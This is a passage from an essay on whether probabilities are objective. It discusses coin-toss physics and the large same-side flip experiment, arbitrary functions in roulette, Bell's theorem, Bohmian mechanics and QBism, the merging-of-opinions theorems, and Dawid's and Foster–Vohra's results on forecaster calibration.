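Other methods use different assumptions to get from past to future. Anna's regret bound holds for the next 1,000 days whatever the weather, but it is useful only if at least one of the forecasters does well on those days. Raginsky and Recht can measure how far a new patient's readings are from old ones, but they can't know in advance how much more complicated a rule would have to be to fit the new patient's diagnosis too. In the example with x = (1, 0.1), the new y could have been 200, which would have made the error enormous. Their bound is informative about the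 future only if we assume that a fairly simple rule will fit both old and new cases.

Hennig doubts that anyone can learn about one case from another without deciding that some differences between them are irrelevant. One of his examples is a 2005 analysis that combined eight studies of homeopathy and found no evidence that it worked better than a placebo. The analysts treated the differences between the studies as i.i.d., so the effective sample size was eight studies rather than several thousand patients. Only two of the eight used prescriptions matched to the individual patient, which many homeopaths consider the only proper method. Someone who already thinks that homeopathy is a placebo can reasonably ignore this difference, but the analysis won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think so.

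Past data can't establish that a process will stay the same, and Hennig points out that no amount of data can distinguish i.i.d. results from results with sufficiently irregular dependence. So an objectivist who appeals to a stable process also needs an assumption about the future, at least as strong as the hospital's judgement that order doesn't matter.

Giving up the distribution has drawbacks. Without some substitute for i.i.d. sampling, even cut-offs cannot be learned. Raginsky and Recht say that some standard techniques have no straightforward deterministic version, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over many models, and bounds that depend on the symmetry of random samples. Höltgen and Williamson can keep a bound of the second kind because they count every possible sample from their population, which preserves the symmetry.

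Without a true process, statisticians also have no single target to estimate. If each blood reading had a true probability of illness, a hospital that knew it could use it for every decision, from ordering cheap tests to scheduling risky operations. If there is no such probability, the best model for deciding on tests may not be the best for deciding on operations. Höltgen and Williamson welcome this, because it obliges people to say what a prediction is for and which errors matter most. An objectivist will see it as a reason to keep assuming a true process, at least where different models agree closely enough to suggest that they are approaching the same probabilities.

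## Does physics supply objective chances?

Objectivists who can't say what distribution produced the crime figures may still hope to find chances in physics. Coins and roulette wheels are the traditional examples, but a tossed coin obeys mechanical laws that seem to determine how it lands. Popper thought these were bad examples because "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism" (quoted in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, 2009). Other philosophers, including Barry Loewer and David Albert, defend objective probabilities in the physics of gases and heat, even where the underlying laws are deterministic.

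### The mechanics of a coin toss

Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a machine that flips coins. *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (Kestenbaum, 2004) reports that identical launches produced identical landings. When people flip coins, the height and speed of the flip and the angle of the catch vary, and the result varies with them.

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed how the result of a coin toss depends on the launch. Mahadevan and Yong (2011) summarise his analysis in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*. His idealised coin has no thickness, starts heads up, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and doesn't bounce. If someone throws it up at 2.45 metres a second and catches it at the height it left, it spends half a second in the air. At 20 turns a second it turns over exactly ten times and lands heads. It also lands heads at any spin from 19.5 to 20.5 turns a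 second, tails from 20.5 to 21.5, heads again from 21.5 to 22.5, and so on. If the person throws it twice as fast, it stays up for a full second and these bands are half as wide. The result of a vigorous toss therefore depends on differences in spin that are too small for most people to control.

In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery dropped the assumption that the coin spins end over end. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the heads side. While the coin is in the air, the arrow circles around a fixed axis. In an end-over-end toss, the arrow is at right angles to the axis, so it swings from straight up to straight down and back, and points upwards half the time. If the coin wobbles, the angle is smaller. At 80 degrees, an arrow that starts straight up never comes closer than 20 degrees to straight down. More than half of its circle lies above the horizontal, so heads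 faces up more than half the time. For a vigorous toss with an angle ψ between 45 and 90 degrees, the probability that the coin lands the way it started is

1/2 + arcsin(cot²ψ)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. This is 0.51 at 80 degrees, 0.54 at 70 and 0.61 at 60. At 45 degrees or less, the coin never turns over at all. After filming real flips, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51% of the time.

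The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who helped to test this prediction, admits in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* that he couldn't see why the starting side should matter after the first rotation. It matters because the launch fixes the circle the arrow traces for the whole flight, and that circle always passes through the starting direction. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains this geometry with a simulation.

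### 350,757 flips

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) report the test in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people flipped 44 kinds of coin in sequences of about 100, and some people flipped for up to 12 hours in a day. They chose the first starting side at random, caught the coin in the hand, recorded how it landed, and began the next flip with that side up, filming themselves as they went.

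The coin landed on its starting side in 178,079 of the 350,757 flips, or 50.8%. That is more than nine standard deviations above the roughly 175,379 expected if the probability had been one half for every flip. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, and the kind of coin made virtually no difference.

The flippers differed in their same-side proportions, which ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, with many close to 50%. Leaving out the four people with the highest proportions lowers the overall figure to 50.6%. The bias also faded with practice. The researchers estimate that the same-side proportion began at about 51.5%, and that some 10,000 flips might remove nearly all of the bias. So the flips were not identically distributed, even for the same person.

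This is strong evidence of a bias but weaker evidence of its cause. The films weren't good enough to measure the wobble, so nobody has shown that the wobbliest flippers had the largest bias. Most of the flippers were also co-authors who knew the hypothesis, and the researchers can't completely rule out that some of them influenced the results.

The probability that a coin lands heads depends on what a person knows. For someone who doesn't know which side faced up at the start, it is one half, both before and after the experiment. Someone who learns that the coin started heads up might have said one half in 2006 and would now say about 0.508. If they also know that the flipper is the person with the 60.1% record, they might say 0.6. Someone who could measure the launch precisely would say 0 or 1.

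An objectivist can say that the second person was slightly wrong in 2006, because coins were already more likely to land the way they started. A subjectivist can agree that people's hands made coins wobble in 2006 and that coins landed on their starting side more often than not. They disagree about whether there was also a correct probability of 0.508. The experiment gives little support to that exact number, since a different group of people, or the same group after more practice, would have produced a different one.

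### A spinning wheel and almost any croupier

Some philosophers believe that mechanics can supply objective probabilities even when it determines every result. Their argument rests on the method of arbitrary functions, which Poincaré developed for roulette. According to *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013), Johannes von Kries had the basic idea earlier, but without a precise proof.

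Suppose a wheel has alternating red and black wedges and a fixed pointer, and the colour at the pointer when the wheel stops depends only on the speed of the spin. A croupier spins it at between 1 and 3 turns a second. Within that range, suppose the winning colour changes every time the speed increases by 0.01, starting with red. There are then 100 red bands of speed and 100 black ones. The probability of red depends on how probable the different speeds are:

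| Probability of different speeds | Probability of red |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the speed | 0.5 |
| Spread evenly over the square of the speed | 0.49875 |
| Rises steadily from 0 at the slowest speed to its highest value at the fastest | 0.4975 |
| Entirely within the red bands | 1 |

The first three answers are nearly the same because each red band has a black neighbour whose speeds are almost equally probable. Suppose the probability density of the speed changes by at most m per unit of speed, the bands have width w, and the speeds cover a range R. The probability of red is then within mwR/4 of one half. In the third row, m is 0.5, so the limit is 0.0025, and the answer is below one half by exactly that amount. As the bands become thinner, the probability approaches one half for any fixed m.

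In *Less is Different* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield describes two routes to this limit. Poincaré let the number of wedges grow to infinity, which is impossible for a real wheel. The mathematician Eberhard Hopf kept the number of wedges fixed and let the wheel spin ever faster, which also makes the bands thinner. Real wheels can't spin infinitely fast either, but Butterfield notes that such analyses can show how close a realistic spin comes to one half. If a wheel has only two wedges and turns less than once, even an unskilled croupier can choose the colour.

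The method does better here than the principle of indifference did with the cube factory, where the answer varied from 1/2 to 1/8. Spreading belief evenly over the square of the wheel's speed instead of the speed changes the probability of red by only about 0.001. People with different beliefs about how the croupier spins the wheel can therefore nearly agree on the probability of red.

### Where does the smooth distribution come from?

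The last row of the table shows what the method leaves open. No law of mechanics prevents a croupier from always using speeds in the red bands, so someone has to justify ruling out such distributions. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) adds that the justification must not itself rely on probabilities, since otherwise the method would assume the probabilities it is meant to explain.

Philosophers disagree about whether the method of arbitrary functions gives objective probabilities a physical foundation. According to *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (Bonds, Burson and colleagues, 2024), Marshall Abrams, Michael Strevens, Jacob Rosenthal and Carl Hoefer think it does. Wayne Myrvold thinks it only limits what rational people should agree to believe. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* starts from the initial beliefs that reasonable people could hold.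 This gives a probability that different people share, but it depends on a standard of reasonableness that de Finetti would have refused to call objective.

Strevens's attempt is the most developed. He calls the wheel "microconstant" because red takes up the same share of every small interval of speeds, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Tychomancy*. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, he argues that the arbitrary functions themselves have little philosophical use, and he relies on facts about actual frequencies instead. Schwarz notes in *Microequiprobability* that the reasoning works for frequencies as well as probabilities. If the speeds of many actual spins are spread smoothly, about half the results will be red.

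Using frequencies avoids the circularity but creates another problem. If a croupier spins the wheel 1,000 times, each of the 200 bands receives five spins on average, which is too few for the record to look smooth at that scale. Saying that the red bands and their black neighbours received about the same number of spins overall is almost the same as saying that red came up about half the time, which is what we wanted to explain. Strevens can appeal to a much larger record of how people spin wheels, but then we need a reason to think that record applies to this croupier. Schwarz similarly objects that, for systems with many interacting parts, Strevens assumes a probability measure over the initial states without saying what it represents.

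Whether a distribution is smooth also depends on the scale used to measure speed. Suppose a peculiar scale made every red band nine times as wide as every black one. Belief spread evenly on that scale would give red a probability of 0.9. An objectivist can reply that speed appears in the laws of mechanics and the peculiar scale does not. This is a good reason to prefer speed, but the preference is a judgement about how people ought to spread their beliefs, and it doesn't follow from the wheel's mechanics.

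The coin experiment shows the same limitation in real data. In a vigorous toss, the speed and spin hardly affect the probability, because the heads and tails bands are so thin. But the angle of the wobble does affect it. The probability is 0.51 at 80 degrees and 0.61 at 60, so it depends on how a particular person tends to flip.

Any agreement that the method produces also depends on what people know. In *Unknown Quantum States*, Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) compare two roulette players. One knows nothing about the spin and gives each of the 37 numbers a probability of 1/37. The other has seen how the croupier launched the ball, and favours one group of numbers. Caves, Fuchs and Schack consider it meaningless to ask which player has the true probability. Höltgen and Williamson mention a real example of such an informed player, in which Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat casinos with home-made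 devices.

### Irregular results and Bell's theorem

A radium atom seems different from a roulette ball because physicists know of nothing they could measure to predict when the atom will decay. In quantum theory, physicists use a quantum state to describe how a system was prepared, and the Born rule gives the probabilities of measurement results from that state. For example, a photon polarised at 30 degrees to a filter's axis passes through with probability cos²30°, or 0.75.

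Irregular results alone can't show that nature is random. *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019) points out that some deterministic systems, called chaotic, pass every statistical test for randomness. Better evidence comes from a theorem that the physicist John Bell published in 1964. We can explain it with a later version in the form of a game.

Anna and Bob are in separate laboratories. In each round, a random device gives each of them question 0 or question 1, and each answers yes or no. They win if their answers match, except that when both get question 1 they win only if their answers differ. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but they can't communicate during a round. A plan consists of four answers, one for each person and question. To win in every case, Anna's answer to question 0 would have to match both of Bob's answers, so Bob's two answers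 would be the same. But Anna's answer to question 1 would have to match Bob's answer to question 0 and differ from his answer to question 1. Every plan therefore fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases and wins at most 75% of the time. Choosing plans at random doesn't help, since an average over plans can't beat the best plan.

Quantum theory predicts that Anna and Bob can win about 85% of the time if they base their answers on measurements of entangled particles, whose joint quantum state can't be split into a separate state for each particle. In 2015 physicists at Delft played the game with electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, too far for light to carry the question from one side to the other before the answer was complete. The physicists won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. Players limited to plans would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but groups using photons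 obtained far stronger evidence in the same year.

The 75% limit rests on three assumptions:

- Anna's answer doesn't depend on Bob's question or answer, and his doesn't depend on hers.
- The choice of questions is independent of whatever the particles carry.
- Each round has a single definite result.

At least one of these three assumptions must be false. Determinism isn't one of them, because the limit also applies to theories in which particles behave randomly. The experiments therefore rule out any theory that satisfies all three, whether or not it contains chances, but they allow deterministic theories that reject one.

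### A deterministic theory of atoms

Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, is such a theory. Its particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. A particle's motion can depend instantly on the positions of distant particles, so the theory violates the first assumption. Nobody can use this dependence to send a message, but it is hard to reconcile with relativity.

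In this theory, the initial positions determine when a radium atom will decay, and 0.0004 reflects our ignorance of them. As Bonds and colleagues explain, the theory agrees with the Born rule if the initial positions follow the distribution given by the squared size of the wave. If positions follow this distribution at one time, they follow it at all later times. Detlef Dürr and his colleagues argue that they follow it in typical Bohmian universes, and that measurements in such a universe typically show frequencies close to the Born rule's. Others dispute this explanation. As with the roulette wheel, we need a reason to accept a particular starting distribution.

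A roulette player who watches the ball closely can beat 1/37, but if the Bohmian distribution holds, nobody can learn enough about the particles' positions to beat the Born rule. Every observer who knows the quantum state should then assign the same probability to a result, even though that result is determined. An objectivist can regard this probability as correct for everyone without claiming that anything in nature happens by chance.

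In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state evolves deterministically and every possible result occurs in some branch of the world, which contradicts the third assumption. David Wallace argues that a rational person in such a world must still use the Born rule to guide decisions. In theories where measurement produces one result at random, the Born probabilities are good candidates for chances. *Does Chance Hide Necessity?* (2014) argues that even these are defined only once we specify the measuring equipment. On this view, a photon has no probability of passing a filter until someone chooses the filter's angle.

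Bonds and colleagues also apply the method of arbitrary functions to a simple model of a quantum measurement. They show that, in a certain limit, many different distributions of a small disturbance lead to the Born rule. The model is controversial, and they don't take a position on whether the resulting probabilities are objective. *Schrodinger Was Right!* (2026) also takes from Poincaré the concept of probability that physicists should use when experiments on atoms give apparently random results. Experiments have not settled which of these accounts is correct, because most of them make the same predictions for every test done so far.

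### The unknown quantum state

Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack accept quantum theory's predictions and still agree with de Finetti. In the view they developed, QBism, a quantum state represents one person's degrees of belief about what will happen to them if they make a measurement. When Anna learns the result of her measurement and changes her mind about Bob's particle, nothing happens to the particle.

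Physicists often say that a device produces particles in an unknown quantum state, and they measure many of the particles to find out what the state is. If a state is somebody's belief, an unknown state seems to be a belief that nobody has. Caves and colleagues joke that we would have to imagine a man inside the device who knows the state. They wrote before QBism had its name, and they call quantum states "states of knowledge", where QBists now call them beliefs.

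Their solution follows de Finetti's treatment of the thumbtack. Suppose Anna judges that the order of the particles doesn't matter, and would judge the same however many the device produced. The quantum de Finetti theorem, which Robin Hudson and Graham Moody proved in 1976 and Caves and colleagues proved more simply, then implies that her state for any N particles has the form

ρ⁽ᴺ⁾ = ∫ P(ρ) ρ⊗ᴺ dρ.

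Here ρ⊗ᴺ is the joint state of N independent particles, each in the state ρ, and P(ρ) is a probability distribution over states. Anna can calculate as if the device kept producing one unknown state, but she only has to believe in her own overall state for the N particles. The theorem holds in standard quantum theory, which uses complex numbers, but fails in a version that uses only real numbers.

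Suppose Anna assigns probability 0.5 to a beam's photons all being polarised at 30 degrees to a vertical filter and 0.5 to their all being polarised at 60 degrees. Bob assigns 0.1 and 0.9. Each photon passes the filter with probability 0.75 if polarised at 30 degrees and 0.25 if polarised at 60 degrees. If 14 of the first 20 photons pass, the evidence favours 30 degrees by a factor of 3⁸, or 6,561. Anna's probability for 30 degrees rises to 0.9998 and Bob's to 0.9986, so they now make almost identical forecasts.

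This filter couldn't distinguish 30 degrees to the right from 30 degrees to the left, since photons would pass with probability 0.75 either way. Anna and Bob would need to measure at other angles too. Caves and colleagues prove that a sufficiently informative set of measurements brings people's probabilities into agreement, provided they agree on exchangeability and their initial distributions rule nothing out. This explains how people can agree without assuming that a true state exists, but, like de Finetti's original theorem, it doesn't show that no true state exists.

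### The Pusey–Barrett–Rudolph theorem

In 2012 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published a theorem against one way of treating quantum states as information. They assume that each system has a real physical condition, which determines the probabilities of measurement results, and that systems prepared separately have independent conditions. If quantum states are only information about these conditions, two different states should sometimes be compatible with the same condition. In the same way, Anna could believe to degree 0.5 that a coin will land heads, and Bob could believe it to degree 0.6 about the same coin.

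Suppose a photon's condition were sometimes compatible with both the "vertical" state and the "diagonal" state, which is at 45 degrees. Two sources each prepare a photon in one of these states, so there are four possible preparations. Sometimes both photons will be in conditions compatible with either state, and the pair will then be compatible with all four preparations.

Quantum theory allows a joint measurement of the pair with four possible results, each of which has probability 0 under a different one of the four preparations. One of the results must occur, but whichever does, the pair's condition is compatible with a preparation that makes it impossible. This is a contradiction, so the two states can't share a condition. With more photons, the argument extends to any two different pure states (states that leave no uncertainty about the preparation). Under the two assumptions, the quantum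 state therefore reflects something physically real.

QBists answer by rejecting the first assumption. They hold that a quantum state expresses a person's expectations about their own experience, not information about a hidden condition that determines the probabilities of results, so the theorem doesn't apply. Experimenters have tried the joint measurement with trapped ions and, in 2025, on a superconducting quantum processor. These experiments can't refute QBism, because QBists make the same predictions as other physicists.

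The answer is consistent, but it makes QBism harder to believe, because QBists then have to explain why different laboratories find the same frequencies. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) argues that everyone who follows the same experimental protocol measures the same probabilities because chance is an objective part of nature. The quantum de Finetti theorem can explain why people who see steady frequencies come to agree, but not why the frequencies are steady.

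QBists accept that the world constrains beliefs. They treat the Born rule as a rule that people add to coherence because of what the world is like. If Anna is certain that a photon would pass a vertical filter, coherence alone allows her any probability that it would pass a filter at 30 degrees, but the Born rule requires 0.75. An objectivist will say that this requirement amounts to an objective chance. QBists can reply that it only connects one of Anna's beliefs with another, and that her initial certainty is still a personal judgment.

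### Would quantum chances help a lender?

Höltgen and Williamson object that nobody has the data or computing power to work out the quantum chance of heads on a particular coin toss. Even if the objectivist is right about atoms, this objection applies equally to a borrower's chance of default or a candidate's chance of winning an election.

Suppose 100 borrowers have the same income and credit history. In one case, each has a quantum chance of default of 0.05. In another, five have a chance of 0.96, because events that will ruin them are already under way, and the other 95 have a chance of 0.002. The lender should expect about five defaults in either case. Because each borrower repays or defaults only once, the lender could learn very little from one set of results about which case is real. A model that gives every borrower a probability of 0.05 is equally useful to the lender in both cases,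 even though no borrower in the second case has a 0.05 chance of default.

An objectivist can say that the model estimates the average chance in the group. This gives 0.05 a physical meaning, but the average depends on who belongs to the group. Höltgen and Williamson imagine that only three people in the whole population share a certain very high income and other favourable attributes, and that two of them default. Few lenders would refuse such a person a loan on the grounds that the true probability of default is 2/3. They would rely on the broader pattern that people with high incomes usually repay, and choosing how broad a pattern to use is a modelling decision.

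Spiegelhalter, writing in Scientific American, believes that quantum effects on everyday events are negligible. If he is right and the larger-scale laws are deterministic, the physical chance that a candidate will win may already be close to 0 or 1 several months before the vote. A forecaster who says 0.6 is then not estimating that chance, and 0.6 would probably be far from it, but it may still be a sensible summary of the polls.

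The method of arbitrary functions doesn't help here either. In roulette, a slightly faster spin can change red to black, and a slightly faster one still changes it back, so information about the speed is useful only if it is extremely precise. Strevens, whom Höltgen and Williamson quote, thinks gambling probabilities look objective because they are so stable when people learn more. By contrast, a lender who learns that a borrower has just lost their job has good reason to raise a probability of 0.05 substantially.

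Physics can supply the probabilities in social data from randomized experiments. The doctors who chose four of their eight patients by lot could have used a radioactive source instead. If decay really is a matter of chance, each of the 70 possible allocations could then have had a physical chance of 1/70.

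## Does agreement among forecasters reveal a true probability?

Objectivists who can't find a tack's chance of landing point up in the laws of physics can look for signs of it in people's opinions. People who start with different opinions about this chance often nearly agree after watching the tack being tossed for a while. Objectivists argue that these people must be tracking something, and that the obvious candidate is the true probability.

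Suppose Anna starts with the uniform prior, Beta(1,1). Emma thinks that tacks usually land point up and starts with Beta(10,2). These are their probabilities that the next toss lands point up:

| Tosses seen | Anna | Emma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 7 up in 10 | 0.667 | 0.773 |
| 70 up in 100 | 0.696 | 0.714 |
| 700 up in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.702 |

But arithmetic alone would have brought them together. After k ups in n tosses, Emma's probability minus Anna's is

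(9n − 10k + 8)/((n + 2)(n + 12)).

After 1,000 tosses, this difference is at most 0.009, whatever the results. If the tack had alternated between up and down, Anna would say 0.500 and Emma 0.504, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every toss. Anna and Emma agree because both ignore the order of the tosses and neither has a prior strong enough to outweigh 1,000 results. They would have agreed even if there were no true probability of the tack landing point up, so their agreement is not evidence that there is one.

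### When opinions merge

In 1962 the American mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for all the events in an endless series of outcomes x₁, x₂, and so on. Both people see the same outcomes and update by Bayes' theorem. Suppose that P gives probability 0 only to events that also have probability 0 under Q. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

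the largest value of |P(E | x₁, ..., xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, ..., xₙ)| over all events E approaches 0 as n grows.

If neither person gives probability 0 to anything the other thinks possible, both are certain that their opinions will merge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this condition as agreement about which events are possible.

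The ratio of the probabilities that two people give to the record so far shows why the theorem holds. For Emma and Anna, this ratio is 1.43 after seven ups in ten tosses and 1.34 after 700 in 1,000, and it settles at about 1.33 if the proportion of ups settles at 70%. The ratio always settles when two opinions meet the condition. If the two people still disagreed much about future tosses, the results would keep changing it. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a full proof based on this idea.

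Opinions about the distant future merge much more slowly than forecasts of the next toss. After 700 ups in 1,000 tosses, Anna's and Emma's forecasts of the next toss differ by only 0.002. But Anna's probability that the long-run proportion of ups will be above 0.7 is about 0.49, and Emma's is about 0.55. In a simulation by QuantEcon, two people with the opposed priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1) watched a coin that landed heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differed by about 0.01, but their probabilities for at least one event still differed by 0.23.

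If the condition fails, data may not bring people into agreement. Suppose one person is certain that the tack's long-run proportion of ups is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75. Neither will change their estimate after 700 ups in 1,000 tosses, or even after a million tosses. Each considers every finite record possible, so no record can force either to change their mind, though each is certain that the other is wrong about the long run. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

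Even if two people satisfy the condition, their opinions may never merge if they are coherent only in de Finetti's sense. The theorem assumes that probabilities add up over infinite lists of events, whereas de Finetti required this only for finite lists. Suppose Anna is certain that a coin is fair. Emma gives probability 1/2 to the coin being fair and 1/2 to it being fair until some day and landing heads ever after, but she gives probability 0 to each particular day on which the change might happen, which de Finetti's rules allow. Both of Emma's hypotheses then give every finite record of tosses the same probability, so no data can change her mind. She will always give probability 1/2 to the coin eventually landing heads forever, and Anna will always give it 0. De Finetti might not have objected, because nobody could ever settle a bet on this event.

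### Does the posterior find the truth?

An objectivist wants people to agree with the truth as well as with each other. A prior is consistent at a value of θ if, when the data come from that value, the posterior almost certainly concentrates around it. In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that every prior is consistent at all values of θ except for a set to which the prior itself gives probability 0.

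The exceptions can include almost every value of θ. *Bayesian Orgulity*, by the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013), gives the example of someone certain that a coin has a one-third chance of heads, whose prior is consistent only at that value. It also describes results by the statistician David Freedman. If an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent at θ exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of θ, however small, as Anna's and Emma's priors do for every θ. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors are inconsistent at typical values of θ.

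In 1986 Diaconis and Freedman found failures in a more practical problem, estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the shape of the error distribution is also unknown. With a standard kind of prior for such problems, a forecaster's beliefs can concentrate on the wrong value as data accumulate, even when the prior does not rule out the right one. A prior that does not rule out the right value is therefore enough to ensure that beliefs settle on it in the thumbtack example, but not in every model.

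A subjectivist can accept all these theorems without believing in a true θ. For Anna, θ is the proportion of tosses that will land point up in the long run, and Doob's theorem means she is certain her forecasts will approach that proportion. Her prior's consistency at 0.65 concerns what she would come to believe if the proportion settled at 0.65. Her rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), approaches whatever limit k/n has, so her forecasts would approach 0.65. This follows from arithmetic, whether or not a distribution produced the tosses.

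The objectivist's version has the awkward consequence that Anna's opinions about the whole future never merge with the supposed truth, although her forecasts of the next toss approach 0.65. If the true distribution is i.i.d. with θ = 0.65, it gives probability 1 to the proportion settling at exactly 0.65, whereas Anna gives this probability 0 because her uniform prior gives no probability to any single value. Her opinions would merge with the truth only if she had given 0.65 itself some probability in advance.

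A proof of consistency also cannot show that there is a true θ to find, because the proof starts by assuming one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, make a similar complaint about theories of machine learning. They leave open whether true probabilities exist, but argue that it is circular to use the i.i.d. assumption to derive a machine's success in learning them.

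### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

We can also compare forecasts with what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who learn each day's result before making the next forecast are certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run.

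His theorem applies to days with the same forecast and, more generally, to days picked by any rule that uses only information available before each day, such as "Tuesdays that follow a dry Monday". If the rule picks infinitely many days, the forecaster believes with probability 1 that the difference between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast on those days will shrink to 0.

Forecasters cannot expect to be wrong in a particular direction. A forecast's error is the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an average of 0 given everything known beforehand. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. So the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. Dawid uses a theorem about fair games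 to show that the average will almost certainly approach 0 and stay close to it.

Dawid found this result disturbing. Suppose it rained on 400 of the 1,000 days to which Anna gave 30%. By her own probabilities, the chance of that much rain was less than one in a billion. It would be sensible for her to say 40% on such days in future. But if Anna is coherent, she had already taken her past errors into account each time she said 30%, and she can't give the same event two probabilities on the same information. She has to put the extra rain down to bad luck. Dawid concluded that people who correct their forecasts in this way are incoherent, but he thought they should do it anyway. In his view, they should stop trusting their own probabilities when these go wrong, as doctors would with a diagnostic program.

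In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane defended coherence by pointing out that Dawid's forecaster needs a probability for every possible future, including scientific discoveries not yet made, and must decide in advance how to respond to each. No human being could do this. His reply is fair, but it means that the theorem describes an imaginary forecaster. Real people who notice 400 wet days may well have a reason to reconsider their probabilities.

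The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that forecasters who never learn the results and regard the events as exchangeable should expect to be well calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. For example, someone who answers general-knowledge questions without learning whether they were right may reasonably worry about being overconfident on every question.

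Dawid cites a 1977 study by the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler, which found that experienced weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, were on the whole well calibrated. A review published the same year reported some poor calibration in other tasks. The forecasters' calibration is good evidence that practised people can match their probabilities to frequencies, but it is weak evidence for true probabilities. A forecaster who gave the local average frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated too. And the days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain could be a mixture of days when rain was certain and days when it was impossible.

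The statistician Harry Roberts suggested in 1968 that the true probability of rain could be the long-run frequency on days alike in all relevant respects. Dawid doubts that different forecasters would agree on which days those are.

Calibrated forecasts are useful whether or not a true probability exists. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor market can pay £20 a day for a cover, and loses £100 if it rains on an uncovered day. If a calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on 30 of them, so always covering the market costs £2,000 and never covering it costs £3,000. This calculation uses the number of wet days, not a true probability of rain on any particular day. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) uses calibration on a finite set of predictions to explain, in general, why probabilities help people make decisions.

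### An opponent who controls the weather

Dawid asked in 1982 whether a coherent forecaster could learn from mistakes so well that no sequence of outcomes would show any miscalibration. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that this is impossible.

Suppose an opponent controls the weather and knows each day's forecast. The opponent makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise, so it rains on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one. However long this continues, the forecasts for at least one of these two groups of days will differ from the actual frequency of rain by an average of at least 50 percentage points. The argument works against any fixed forecasting method, coherent or not.

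The opponent's advantage is knowing the forecast before choosing the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can overcome this advantage by randomizing the forecasts. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts and weather, but must choose each day's weather before seeing that day's forecast.

A simplified version of such a method uses ten bands of forecasts, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. If the share of rainy days among those given some band falls within that band, or no day has been given that band yet, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, it has rained either too often or too rarely in every band. It can't have rained too rarely in the lowest band or too often in the highest, so somewhere a band with too much rain lies directly below a band with too little. For example, it might have rained on 50 of the 100 days given 30–40%, which is 10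 more than the band allows, and on only 20 of the 100 days given 40–50%, which is 20 too few.

The forecaster then chooses the lower band with probability 2/3 and the upper one with probability 1/3. Rain increases the error in the lower band and reduces the error in the upper band, and dry weather does the opposite. With these odds, the two effects on the sum of the squared errors cancel on average, apart from at most 1 a day. After 10,000 days, the excess or shortfall in any band will therefore typically be no more than about 100 days, or 1% of the total.

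This forecaster knows nothing about the weather and is still well calibrated in the long run. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* extends such guarantees to any list of tests, even an infinite one, where each test checks calibration on selected days, such as odd-numbered days or days after rain. So passing calibration tests that were announced in advance does not show that a forecaster has found true probabilities, or even knows anything about the subject.

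Pomatto and colleagues connect this problem with merging. In their model, an examiner announces a test, and a self-proclaimed expert then states probabilities for the whole future. If the expert may state any opinion that is coherent in roughly de Finetti's sense, an ignorant expert can pass any test that honest experts expect to pass, and with almost the same probability. If the examiner accepts only opinions to which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, some tests can catch an ignorant expert.

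One such test rejects an expert if the data begin with a run of 1s that the expert gave a probability below 5%. An expert who claimed that a coin was fair would fail after five 1s, which have probability 1/32. The test is weak because it can reject an ignorant expert only if the data happen to begin with such a run.

### Are Bayesians too sure of themselves?

Coherent forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated, but each of them would be miscalibrated on some sequences. Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that such sequences are the norm. He imagines two players who take turns writing down finite stretches of weather. The first wants the forecaster to be well calibrated, and the second wants to prevent it.

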